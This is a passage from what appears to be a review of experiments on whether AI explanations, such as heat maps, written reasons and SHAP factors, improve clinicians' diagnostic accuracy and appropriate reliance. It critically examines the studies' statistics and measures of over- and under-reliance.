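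Among lay people, the displays that raised accuracy more when the AI was right also lowered it more when the AI was wrong. Written reasons had the largest effect in both directions and the plain prediction had the smallest. Heat maps raised accuracy by 9.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 15.3 points when it was wrong. For similar photographs, the gain was 10.9 points and the loss was 17.0 points. This pattern would be expected if the displays differed mainly in how persuasive they were. Lay people also trusted written reasons too much. When the prediction was right but dermatologists had rated the explanation as poor, people with written reasons did 11.7 points better than people with heat maps.

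Among the doctors, AI assistance raised the share of correct first diagnoses by 21.5 percentage points, from 11.5%. The gain was 25.8 points for doctors who saw only the prediction and 17.7 points for those who also saw written reasons. This difference of 8.1 points could be due to chance (p = 0.268), since the 95% confidence interval for the effect of adding written reasons runs from a loss of 20.7 points to a gain of 4.4.

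*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT News article about the published paper, describes the same pattern and reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". This matches the averages, but with only about 38 doctors per display, they are weak evidence that written reasons make doctors less accurate.

Written reasons may also have made the doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 among doctors who saw written reasons, compared with 0.08 among doctors without AI (p = 0.018 for the difference). It persisted even when the AI was wrong, whereas the other displays weakened it. However, because the main comparison was with no AI, some of the improvement may have come from the AI's prediction rather than the written reasons. For lay people, by contrast, written reasons made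 confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

### Did the doctors resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors were resilient to wrong predictions, which barely changed their accuracy. This is weak evidence of resilience because the doctors' unaided accuracy was already so low.

The comparison with medical students is more informative because the students did the same task as the doctors. Students relied on the AI more than doctors did, whether it was right or wrong. Xu and colleagues counted participants as "deferential" if they gave correct answers only on images that the AI had got right. Adjusted for other differences, the proportion of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors (p = 0.037).

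This measure doesn't separate deference from lack of knowledge. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI and gets 11.5% of the photographs right. The AI is wrong about two or three of the 12, and if those are as hard as the rest, the doctor has roughly a 74% chance of missing all of them. A doctor who missed them all would count as deferential without ever having followed the AI. The same problem also affects Xu and colleagues' finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any AI advice. People who know less will more often miss the images that the AI gets wrong, even if they don't trust the AI any more than others do.

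Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's suggestion. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, so the recommendation is based mainly on the measure of deference to the AI. Among doctors with written reasons, the share who were deferential was 19.0 percentage points higher when the AI's suggestion came first. Each of those groups had about 19 doctors, so the difference is three or four people.

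### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues reported the best-known positive result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of teaching cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis.

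One group worked without AI. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats:

- The standard output gave a single diagnosis, with little or no explanation.
- The differential diagnosis listed the five most likely diseases in order, with a short justification for each.
- The step-by-step explanation gave one diagnosis and the findings that supported it.

Radiologists with step-by-step explanations were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the standard output (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2, p = 0.040). The second comparison is the measure of usefulness. Compared with no AI, accuracy was 5.0 points higher with the standard output and 2.5 points higher with the ranked list, but neither difference was significant.

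The standard output averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case, so it was not quite a prediction-only condition. That probably makes the explanation's measured benefit too small, but several other features of the experiment could make it too large.

The most serious problem is that GPT-4's diagnoses differed between formats. Spitzer and colleagues asked GPT-4 for each format separately, and it diagnosed 80% of the 20 cases correctly when it wrote step by step and 75% when it gave the standard output, a difference of one case. If radiologists answered a case correctly 90% of the time when the advice was right and never when it was wrong, one extra correct diagnosis from GPT-4 would add 4.5 points to their accuracy. The real effect is probably smaller, since some radiologists would have solved the case despite wrong advice, but it could still account for a good part of the 7.2-point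 difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this problem in two ways, and the results conflict. In one analysis, they kept only the cases on which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct in every format or incorrect in every format. On those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 89.6% with the standard output, but the difference was not significant. With the ranked list, which had been the least helpful format overall, they were right 95.8% of the time.

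The other analysis included all the cases and adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step explanations as with the standard output (p = 0.016).

As Spitzer and colleagues point out, matching removes the cases where AI support made the most difference. But in those cases the formats also differed in whether GPT-4 was right, so they are poor evidence about the explanation itself. The matched comparison better isolates the explanation's effect but uses fewer cases. Both analyses are reasonably consistent with a benefit of about four points, or a smaller one.

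The result also changes with other adjustments. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the standard output was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.081). When they instead adjusted for decision time and text length, the advantage shrank to about 2.5 points. This second adjustment is arguably too strict, because a step-by-step explanation is bound to be longer and take time to read.

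The main analysis compared each radiologist's overall score, so it did not account for chance in which 20 cases they saw. GPT-4 also wrote only one text per case in each format. A different set of 20 cases, or another run of GPT-4 on the same cases, might have produced a different ranking.

### When the radiologists followed GPT-4

Spitzer and colleagues say they got this result because step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether the advice is right. They tested this by recording how often each radiologist's answer matched GPT-4's, which they call adherence. For the ranked list, they counted an answer as a match if it named the first disease listed.

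| GPT-4's advice | Standard output | Ranked list | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, correct explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, correct explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, incorrect explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Step-by-step explanations helped radiologists catch errors compared with the ranked list, but not compared with the standard output. When both diagnosis and explanation were wrong, radiologists overrode the advice 69.6% of the time with step-by-step explanations and 20.0% of the time with the list. They overrode the standard output 69.4% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diseases looks complete, so readers stop thinking of others.

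Step-by-step explanations did raise adherence in one row of the table, where the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong. Radiologists accepted 94.0% of those diagnoses, compared with 81.2% for the standard output. If they had been checking the reasoning closely, a faulty explanation should have made them more hesitant. It seems more likely that the longer text persuaded them, or that they recognised the correct diagnosis and did not need the reasons. Participants in Kayser and colleagues' study responded to written explanations of chest X-rays in the same way.

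Adherence is an imperfect measure of influence, because a radiologist who would have reached the same diagnosis alone also counts as following GPT-4. Some cells of the table are also based on very few cases.

The radiologists rated all the formats about equally helpful, so their ratings did not reflect the difference in accuracy. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who used it. Some of these users rejected correct advice often enough to cancel out what they gained by correcting GPT-4's errors.

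### Marking the bleed on a brain scan

In an experiment with head CT scans, the main problem was that participants rejected the AI's advice. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 participants from ten countries to decide whether patients had bleeding inside the skull (*Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*). The participants were 50 radiologists and 75 novices, who were trainees or physicians from other specialties, according to Yesil's (2026) summary of the final version in *The Lancet Digital Health* (*Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*).

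Each participant read the same 50 cases in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction plus annotations on the scan. The AI was right in 80% of cases. Including a prediction-only session makes it possible to separate the effect of the annotations from the effect of the prediction. Using 50 cases per condition also gives a more precise score for each reader than Xu and colleagues' 12 photographs.

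The annotated predictions improved participants' performance and confidence, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. Participants were also less likely to reject correct advice when it came with annotations, which suggests that the annotations helped beyond the prediction itself. The annotations did not save time. Novices in particular rated annotated advice as more useful than plain advice.

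Yesil reports that the odds of a correct diagnosis were 1.84 times as high with correct, annotated AI advice as with no AI. For a scan that a reader would diagnose correctly 80% of the time unaided, that would mean an increase to 88%. This figure includes the effect of the prediction as well as the explanation, and it leaves out cases where the AI was wrong, so it isn't comparable to Spitzer and colleagues' 7.2 points.

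Gaube and colleagues concluded that under-reliance did more harm than over-reliance, partly because the AI in the experiment made 40 correct predictions and only ten wrong ones. A reader who rejects a tenth of the correct predictions makes four errors, as many as a reader who accepts four of the ten wrong ones. With a less accurate AI, over-reliance would account for more of the harm.

### Why the results differ

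Another positive result comes from skin cancer specialists. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* (2025) reports that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy by 2.8 points compared with a standard AI. Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures, the share of diseased cases that readers get right and the share of healthy ones. The experiments that compare an explanation with the prediction alone now range from a sizeable loss to a sizeable gain:

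| Experiment | Readers | Explanation | Change in accuracy beyond the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Primary care doctors | Written reasons | −8.1 points (not significant) |
| Jin and colleagues | Neurosurgeons and trainees | Heat map | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* | Dermatologists | Dermatologist-style explanation | +2.8 points (significant) |
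| Spitzer and colleagues | Radiologists | Step-by-step text | +7.2 points (significant) |

**Expertise.** Xu and colleagues attribute the difference between the lay people and doctors in their study to medical knowledge. In Zewe's article, Xu says that a clinician "already has a diagnosis in mind" and checks the AI against it, so the clinician catches a bad explanation, while a lay person uses the same explanation to form an opinion. This idea has some support from the comparison between doctors and students and from the finding that non-specialists gained most from correct advice on X-rays.

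Expertise does not explain the differences between the experiments in the table, though. The dermatologists and radiologists gained the most, but they should have gained the least if experts had little use for explanations. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, specialists reading cases from their own field did about five points better with step-by-step explanations than with the standard output. Training also does not reliably protect clinicians from errors, since explanations failed to do so in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. Xu and colleagues' doctors do not appear to have been experts at this task, since they got only about one diagnosis in nine right without help.

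**Format.** Some kinds of explanation may work better than others, but Haag found no significant difference between the three it compared (p = 0.49). The gains over the prediction alone were 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, with intervals too wide to rule out a real difference. Format also doesn't explain the gap between the two most contrasting results in the table, because both came from text written by a version of GPT-4.

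Xu and colleagues had GPT-4V justify another model's prediction, while Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4 explain its own diagnosis. But the step-by-step example that Spitzer and colleagues print also reads like a justification, because it states the diagnosis in its first sentence and then lists the evidence.

Haag turns to cognitive fit theory, from information systems research. According to this theory, people solve a problem better when the information comes in a form that suits the task, because they don't have to translate it first. Haag cites an experiment by Herm on medical images, in which people performed better and tired less with explanations of why the model chose its answer than with explanations of how the model works in general. The theory is plausible, but it is easy to apply after the fact, because researchers can infer whether an explanation fitted the task from whether it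 helped. To test the theory, they would have to say in advance which explanation fits.

The experiments varied in difficulty. Without AI, accuracy ranged from 11.5% for the doctors in Xu and colleagues' study to 82.5% for the neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study. Difficulty alone doesn't predict whether explanations help, since they added no measurable accuracy at either extreme. Spitzer and colleagues split their cases into an easier and a harder half and found a similar trend in both.

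The reader's ability to check what the explanation points to may matter more. A faint bleed on a CT scan is easy to miss but much easier to confirm once someone has marked it, which would explain why the annotations helped most on difficult scans. A radiologist can likewise check whether the findings in a written explanation are on the scan and fit the diagnosis. But a primary care doctor who has rarely seen cutaneous T-cell lymphoma can't tell from a paragraph whether the rash in the photograph is an example of it. A neurosurgeon who already sees the tumour learns little from a heat map that highlights it.

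This account fits more of the results than the others do, but it is a guess that nobody has tested directly. Researchers could test it by showing the same readers equally accurate predictions with two kinds of explanation, some that point to a feature the readers can verify and some that rely on knowledge they lack.

**Model accuracy.** According to the decomposition, a persuasive explanation will help when the model is good and hurt when it is bad. Model accuracy also matters for the effect of the prediction itself. Xu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues in which an AI with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap between doctors' diagnoses on light and dark skin, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. But differences in model accuracy can't explain why Xu and Spitzer and their colleagues reached opposite results, because both groups used an AI that was right about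 75–80% of the time. Haag could not test the effect of model accuracy across studies because too few reported the necessary data.

Timing may also contribute. The surgeons in Jin and colleagues' study saw the heat map only after they had answered twice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians received them before forming a hypothesis but had little effect afterward. If the same is true of explanations, following the advice to let doctors decide first would protect them from some of the AI's errors but also give them less of its help.

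Some of the disagreement may be due to chance. Xu and colleagues' confidence interval for written reasons runs from −20.7 to +4.4 points, and Spitzer and colleagues' interval for step-by-step text from +0.3 to +14.2, so a true benefit of between 0.3 and 4.4 points lies within both. The two estimates are about 15 points apart, with a standard error of roughly seven, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap this large. But they are the most extreme results in the table, and part of Spitzer and colleagues' gain came from better predictions. A benefit of one to three points would be compatible with all four experiments and with Haag's pooled estimate.

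An average of one to three points may also hide large differences between doctors. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues tested a model that estimates fetal age from an ultrasound image and explains its estimate by comparing the image with typical examples. The effect of the explanations varied between clinicians, and some did worse with them than with the prediction alone.

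## Trust and reliance: do clinicians follow the right advice?

An explanation can help one clinician and hurt another because it changes how often each follows the AI. In the fetal-ultrasound experiment by Nicolson and colleagues, one participant agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards. Another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. The model was much more accurate than the participants, so the first participant's average error fell by 7.1 days and the second's rose by 4.4 days. With a poor model, the same changes would probably have had the opposite effects.

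Researchers distinguish trust, which is an attitude towards the system, from reliance, which is what people do with its advice. Many studies of explanations measure only trust, usually with a questionnaire, but patients are affected by what clinicians do with the advice.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from human-factors research. In *Trust in automation*, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. A doctor may therefore trust the pneumonia software but have no time to open it, or distrust it but follow it because she has nothing better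 to go on.

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) supplied the standard terms for errors in relying on automation. It distinguishes use from misuse, which is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse, which is rejecting automation that could have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They illustrate disuse with paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers. For AI advice, the corresponding errors are over-reliance and under-reliance.

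### Why more trust is the wrong goal

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The resolution and specificity of trust also matter. Trust has good resolution if it rises and falls with the system's capability. With poor resolution, a doctor would trust the pneumonia software almost equally whether it was right 95% or 60% of the time. Trust has good specificity if it attaches to particular functions and situations. For example, a doctor might trust the software to find pneumonia but not a collapsed lung, and trust it less when the X-ray came from a portable machine.

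An explanation could improve all of these. Lee and See trace trust in a machine to information about how well it performs, how it works and what its designers intended it for, and an explanation provides some information about how it works. But features unrelated to capability also affect trust. In research they review, cool colours and a balanced layout made people trust a website more, and pilots were more inclined to follow an aid blindly when it included detailed pictures. A crisp heat map might affect a doctor similarly. Lee and See therefore tell designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

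Developers still present greater trust as a success. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* describes software that detects abnormal heart rhythms and explains its output in a written report based on SHAP. Eleven of 12 cardiologists agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction. The article calls this strong validation of the approach, but it also describes the survey as formative feedback. The cardiologists rated a few representative reports, and nobody tested whether they would trust the software less when it was wrong.

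An explanation that only makes people more willing to accept advice helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong, as happened when lay people judged photographs of moles and melanomas. A doctor who accepts every answer will be as accurate as the AI, but one who can tell its right answers from its wrong ones can be more accurate.

Simply raising trust sometimes makes sense. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that if an AI's errors are random and undetectable, people get the best results by always following the AI if it is better than they are on average, and never following it if it is worse. Judging case by case helps only when some errors follow a pattern people can notice, such as a model mistaking chest drains for collapsed lungs.

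Some clinicians trust a model only for particular uses. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) interviewed psychologists at a Danish online clinic as they tried out a model that suggests which treatment programme suits a patient. The psychologists liked seeing the model's uncertainty and the factors for and against each prediction. They were willing to rely on it for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, if it had safeguards such as a flag for suicide risk. They also wanted continuing data on how well it performed, which an explanation of a single prediction cannot provide.

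### Measuring reliance on ten X-rays

To measure reliance, researchers usually record a person's first answer, show the AI's advice and then record the final answer. The table below shows invented data for one doctor and ten X-rays. Each percentage is an estimated probability of pneumonia, and anything above 50% counts as a diagnosis.

| X-ray | Pneumonia? | First estimate | AI advice | Final estimate | What happened |
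|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 (each) | Yes | 70% | 90% | 80% | Right advice confirmed a right answer |
| 6 | Yes | 40% | 90% | 80% | Right advice corrected a wrong answer |
| 7 | No | 70% | 20% | 60% | The doctor rejected right advice |
| 8 | No | 30% | 80% | 70% | Wrong advice overturned a right answer |
| 9 | Yes | 80% | 30% | 70% | The doctor rejected wrong advice |
| 10 | No | 60% | 80% | 70% | Wrong advice confirmed a wrong answer |

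The AI is right on seven X-rays (1–7) and wrong on three (8–10). The simplest measures use only the advice and the final answer:

over-reliance = wrong advice followed / all wrong advice = 2/3 = 67%

under-reliance = right advice rejected / all right advice = 1/7 = 14%

These rates ignore the first answer, which Schemmer and colleagues consider a major disadvantage. X-ray 10 counts as over-reliance even though the doctor was already wrong before seeing the advice. X-rays 1–5 count as good reliance even though the doctor did not need any help. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude every case in which the first answer and the advice agree, and calculate two rates from the rest:

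relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected by following right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice = 1/2 = 50%

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice = 1/2 = 50%

The first rate is calculated from X-rays 6 and 7, and the second from X-rays 8 and 9. A doctor who followed the AI only when it was right would score 100% on both. A doctor who always followed the AI would score 100% on relative AI reliance and 0% on relative self-reliance.

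All four rates treat an answer as simply right or wrong, so they miss smaller shifts in opinion. Weight of advice measures how far a person moves towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI advice − first estimate)

A value of 0 means that the person kept their initial estimate, and 1 means that they adopted the AI's. On X-ray 6, the weight is (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8. It is also 0.8 on X-ray 8, 0.2 on X-rays 7 and 9, and 0.5 on the others. The average is 0.5 for both the right and the wrong advice, so the AI's errors influenced the doctor as much as its correct estimates did. The overall average of 0.5 would not reveal this.

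### How high agreement can hide poor reliance

The doctor's final diagnosis matched the AI's on eight of the ten X-rays, an agreement rate of 80%. Very different behaviour could produce the same rate. The next table compares this doctor with two others who gave the same first answers and differed only on the four disputed X-rays.

| Doctor | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Agreement with AI | Final accuracy |
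|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows right advice and rejects wrong advice | 100% | 100% | 80% | 90% |
| The doctor above | 50% | 50% | 80% | 70% |
| Rejects right advice and follows wrong advice | 0% | 0% | 80% | 50% |

All three doctors started with an accuracy of 70%. The AI helped the first, made no difference to the second and harmed the third, but their agreement rates were identical.

The relative measures have weaknesses too. They leave out X-ray 10, where the AI's advice may have discouraged the doctor from thinking again. They also depend on few cases. If a doctor and an AI are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, only 16% of cases count towards each measure, or about three in a study of 20 cases. Recording a first answer also makes people commit to it before they see the advice, which they might not do at work.

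*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. The results are difficult to compare because the experiments used different measures. Thirteen reported over-reliance, ten reported relative AI reliance and nine reported relative self-reliance. Participants in 20 of the 22 experiments were novices, so this work provides very little evidence about professionals.

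Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants whose explanations included examples had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw only feature-based explanations. But their relative self-reliance was 1.0% to 24.6% lower than that of participants who saw no explanation. The examples apparently made people more willing to give up their own answers, whether wrong or right.

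Overall appropriate reliance can improve without people getting better at spotting errors. If an AI is usually right, people can score better just by following it more often. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised overall appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another, but did not significantly change how often participants overrode wrong advice (40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them).

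### When the model is better than the clinician

Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one trainee obstetrician to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so judging age by eye was unfamiliar to them. Each participant went through 65 images three times, at least a day apart. They worked first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The explanation highlighted regions of the image and showed similar regions from images the model had learned from.

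| Measure | Alone | With the model's estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Agreement with the model | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The model's estimates reduced the mean error by a third (p = 0.008). The further improvement with explanations was not significant (p = 0.6), and neither were the changes in agreement, weight of advice or trust. Nicolson and colleagues compared the stages as if different people had taken part in each, which wastes information. But a paired comparison of the ten individual changes they report gives a similar result, with an average improvement of 1.4 days (95% confidence interval from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7). Explanations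 always came last, so practice could account for some or all of the gain.

Six participants became more accurate with explanations and four became less accurate, with changes ranging from 7.1 days better to 4.6 days worse. Some of this spread is probably chance, because a person's average error would vary between sessions anyway, but the participants' comments suggest that the explanations caused some of it. One participant who improved wrote that seeing where the model was looking "improved my level of trust and understanding". The participant whose agreement fell from 97% to 69% wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped revealing its predictions. Age, experience and prior opinions of AI did not predict who would benefit, although ten people are too few to rule out such a link.

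Fetal age is a number, so advice about it is rarely exactly right or wrong. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compared the model's estimate with the participant's first estimate. If the model's was closer to the truth, they counted moving towards it as appropriate reliance and not moving towards it as under-reliance. If the model's was further from the truth, they counted moving towards it as over-reliance.

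By this definition, reliance was appropriate for 65.8% of images without explanations and 69.2% with them (p = 0.3). With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. This fits with the model's mean error of only 9.4 days on its own. Participants would have done better by copying every estimate than they did with explanations.

That also makes the appropriate-reliance score hard to interpret. On the ten X-rays above, the doctor moved at least a little towards the AI every time, so this definition would count seven cases as appropriate and three as over-reliance. A doctor who copied the AI without looking at the X-rays would get the same score. To show that clinicians can tell good advice from bad, researchers need to compare the clinicians' score with the score they would get by following all of the advice.

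### When clinicians follow wrong advice as often as right advice

*Explainable AI Enhances Glaucoma Referrals, Yet the Human-AI Team Still Falls Short* (Gomez, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested 87 optometrists, who often decide which patients need a specialist. Each optometrist judged 20 patients, choosing between referral to a glaucoma specialist within three months, referral in three to 12 months, and no referral for now. They judged five patients without AI, five with only an AI recommendation, five with a recommendation and the three factors that SHAP ranked as most important, and five with a recommendation and a scorecard. The scorecard came from a model interpretable by design and showed how points for each factor added up to the recommendation.

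The AI was right about four of the five patients in each condition. The last row of the table can be calculated from the two rows above it, because agreement is a weighted average of how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

| Measure | Recommendation only | With three SHAP factors | With scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58% | 60% | 62% |
| Agreement with the AI | 72% | 78% | 79% |
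| Followed wrong advice | 77% | 92% | 85% |
| Followed right advice (calculated) | about 71% | about 75% | about 78% |

Optometrists were right 51% of the time when working alone and did better with the AI. Part of that gain could be practice, since they always worked alone first. Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three AI conditions, and in all of them it was well below the AI's own 80%.

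The last two rows are more worrying because optometrists in every condition followed wrong advice at least as often as right advice. They rejected more than a fifth of the right recommendations and accepted most of the wrong ones. Adding the SHAP factors raised acceptance of right advice by about four points and acceptance of wrong advice by 15 points (p = 0.02 for wrong advice). The scorecard also increased over-reliance, but not significantly.

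This evidence is limited. Each optometrist saw only one wrong recommendation per condition, so the rise from 77% to 92% amounts to 13 more people accepting an error. Gomez and colleagues advise caution, but in the abstract of the final version, *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* (2025), they conclude more firmly that post-hoc explanations increased over-reliance and that both kinds of explanation moved participants' answers closer to the AI's.

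Some of the apparent over-reliance may also have been shared error. The optometrists saw the advice from the start, so nobody knows what they would have answered without it. The correct answer depended on whether and when the patient later had surgery. If the test results looked alarming for a patient who never had surgery, the AI and the optometrist could have made the same mistake independently. Three of the AI's four errors were false alarms, and a cautious optometrist might reasonably refer such patients. However, shared error does not readily explain why over-reliance was higher with the SHAP factors, because Gomez and colleagues assigned the patients to conditions at random.

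The study also shows why trust in a model should be specific to the task. On a larger set of patients, the model behind the SHAP explanations was 77% accurate overall, but it identified only 35% of those who needed surgery within three months. The scorecard model was less accurate overall, at 71%, but identified 69% of these urgent cases. An optometrist who knew only the first model's overall accuracy could wrongly assume that it caught most urgent cases.

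### When researchers measure only acceptance

Some experiments measure how much explanations change clinicians' decisions without establishing whether those decisions should have changed. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (Hur et al., 2025) recruited 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. The clinicians made a decision about each vignette, saw the system's advice and then decided again. The advice came in three forms: the result only, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with both the chart and a clinical explanation.

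The average weight of advice was about 0.5 when clinicians saw only the result, 0.6 when they also saw the SHAP chart, and just over 0.7 when they saw the clinical explanation as well. Ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability rose in the same order. The effect on behaviour was large among senior staff, whose weight of advice rose from 0.34 to 0.57 and then to 0.73. Among clinicians in surgical departments, it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67).

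The experiment provides good evidence that a SHAP chart is more persuasive when someone translates it into clinical language. This is consistent with the heart specialists' liking SHAP charts without knowing what a SHAP value was. But the experiment does not show that the clinicians made better decisions. A weight of advice of 0.7 could help or harm patients, depending on whether the system recommends a better or worse amount of blood than the clinician would have ordered. To find out whether decisions improved, researchers would have to include wrong recommendations and check whether the clinical explanation made clinicians accept those more readily too.

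It is also unclear whether the clinical explanation was persuasive because it contained more information than the chart alone or because it was in words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with another attribution method among medical students and members of the public. Participants said they understood and trusted the other method more. But when the researchers took format into account, only its text version did better than the SHAP chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred reading text. A hospital could therefore increase acceptance by rewriting its explanations, without making the advice or the explanations more accurate.

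### When stated trust and behaviour diverge

Evidence on whether explanations raise clinicians' trust is mixed. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust* (Rosenbacke et al., 2024) screened 778 articles and found ten that tested this with practising clinicians. Trust increased in five studies, did not change in three, and rose or fell depending on the type and quality of the explanation in the other two. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust, while complex or contradictory ones could lower it. All ten studies had at least a moderate risk of bias.

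The ten studies measured different things. A survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan related one opinion to another, finding that those who considered AI results more explainable were more inclined to trust and use them. In a study of pathologists, 70% agreed that explanations had increased their trust. One study used radiologists' confidence as a proxy for trust, another relied on two physicians, and a third did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. Five of the ten results were positive, but that count is weak evidence of how much explanations raise trust and even weaker evidence of whether they should.

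Two of the ten studies, both by Naiseh and colleagues, looked more closely at behaviour. In one, 41 medical practitioners made decisions about chemotherapy prescriptions with four kinds of explanation. They were more inclined to accept recommendations that came with explanations, but the explanations did not help them identify incorrect recommendations. In the other, doctors and pharmacists sometimes skipped explanations that seemed redundant or slow to read, or consulted them only to confirm what they already thought. Clinicians who do this may sincerely report that explanations increase their trust.

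Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. The optometrists in Gomez and colleagues' study rated their trust in the AI about equally with and without explanations (p = 0.895), but they accepted more wrong recommendations when they saw the SHAP factors. They reported taking the AI's advice into account more with the scorecard than with the SHAP factors, although they agreed with it almost equally often in both cases. More than half preferred the scorecard, and only 2.3% preferred a recommendation without an explanation. Rosenbacke and colleagues include Gaube and colleagues' X-ray study among the three with no effect on trust, but explanations in that study improved non-specialists' accuracy.

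The participants in the fetal-ultrasound experiment ended with lower opinions of AI even though it had made them much more accurate. Their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such a model in practice fell from 4.3 to 3.5 out of 5 (p = 0.046). However, those who found the explanations helpful tended to be the ones whose errors shrank when they had them (r = −0.74). Nicolson and colleagues contrast this with an earlier study by Nagendran and colleagues, in which clinicians' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with its influence on their prescribing.

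Larger experiments outside medicine suggest that stated reliance predicts actual reliance, but only weakly. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied more on an AI system were more likely to follow its advice (r = 0.425), and their ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it. People who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on the system less.

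Trust may matter more in a hospital than these experiments suggest, because most participants have to look at the advice, while a doctor on a ward can often ignore it. Lee and See describe how distrust can then sustain itself, since people who do not use a system never see it perform well. A trust questionnaire might help predict which doctors will stop opening the software, but researchers still have to watch those who keep using it make decisions to find out whether they follow the right advice.

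## Can explanations help clinicians catch the AI's errors?

Some of the strongest support for clinical explanations comes from a safety argument. If the pneumonia software shows that it based its score on a chest drain, the doctor will discount the score and the patient will come to no harm. The argument has four premises:

1. The clinician looks at the explanation.
2. The explanation looks different when the AI is wrong.
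3. The clinician recognises the difference.
4. The clinician then overrides the advice.

All four steps have to succeed for the same patient, so their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded, explanations lead doctors to correct 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the AI's errors. Doctors would have caught some of those errors anyway, so the benefit is smaller than 41%.

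### Where intensive care doctors looked

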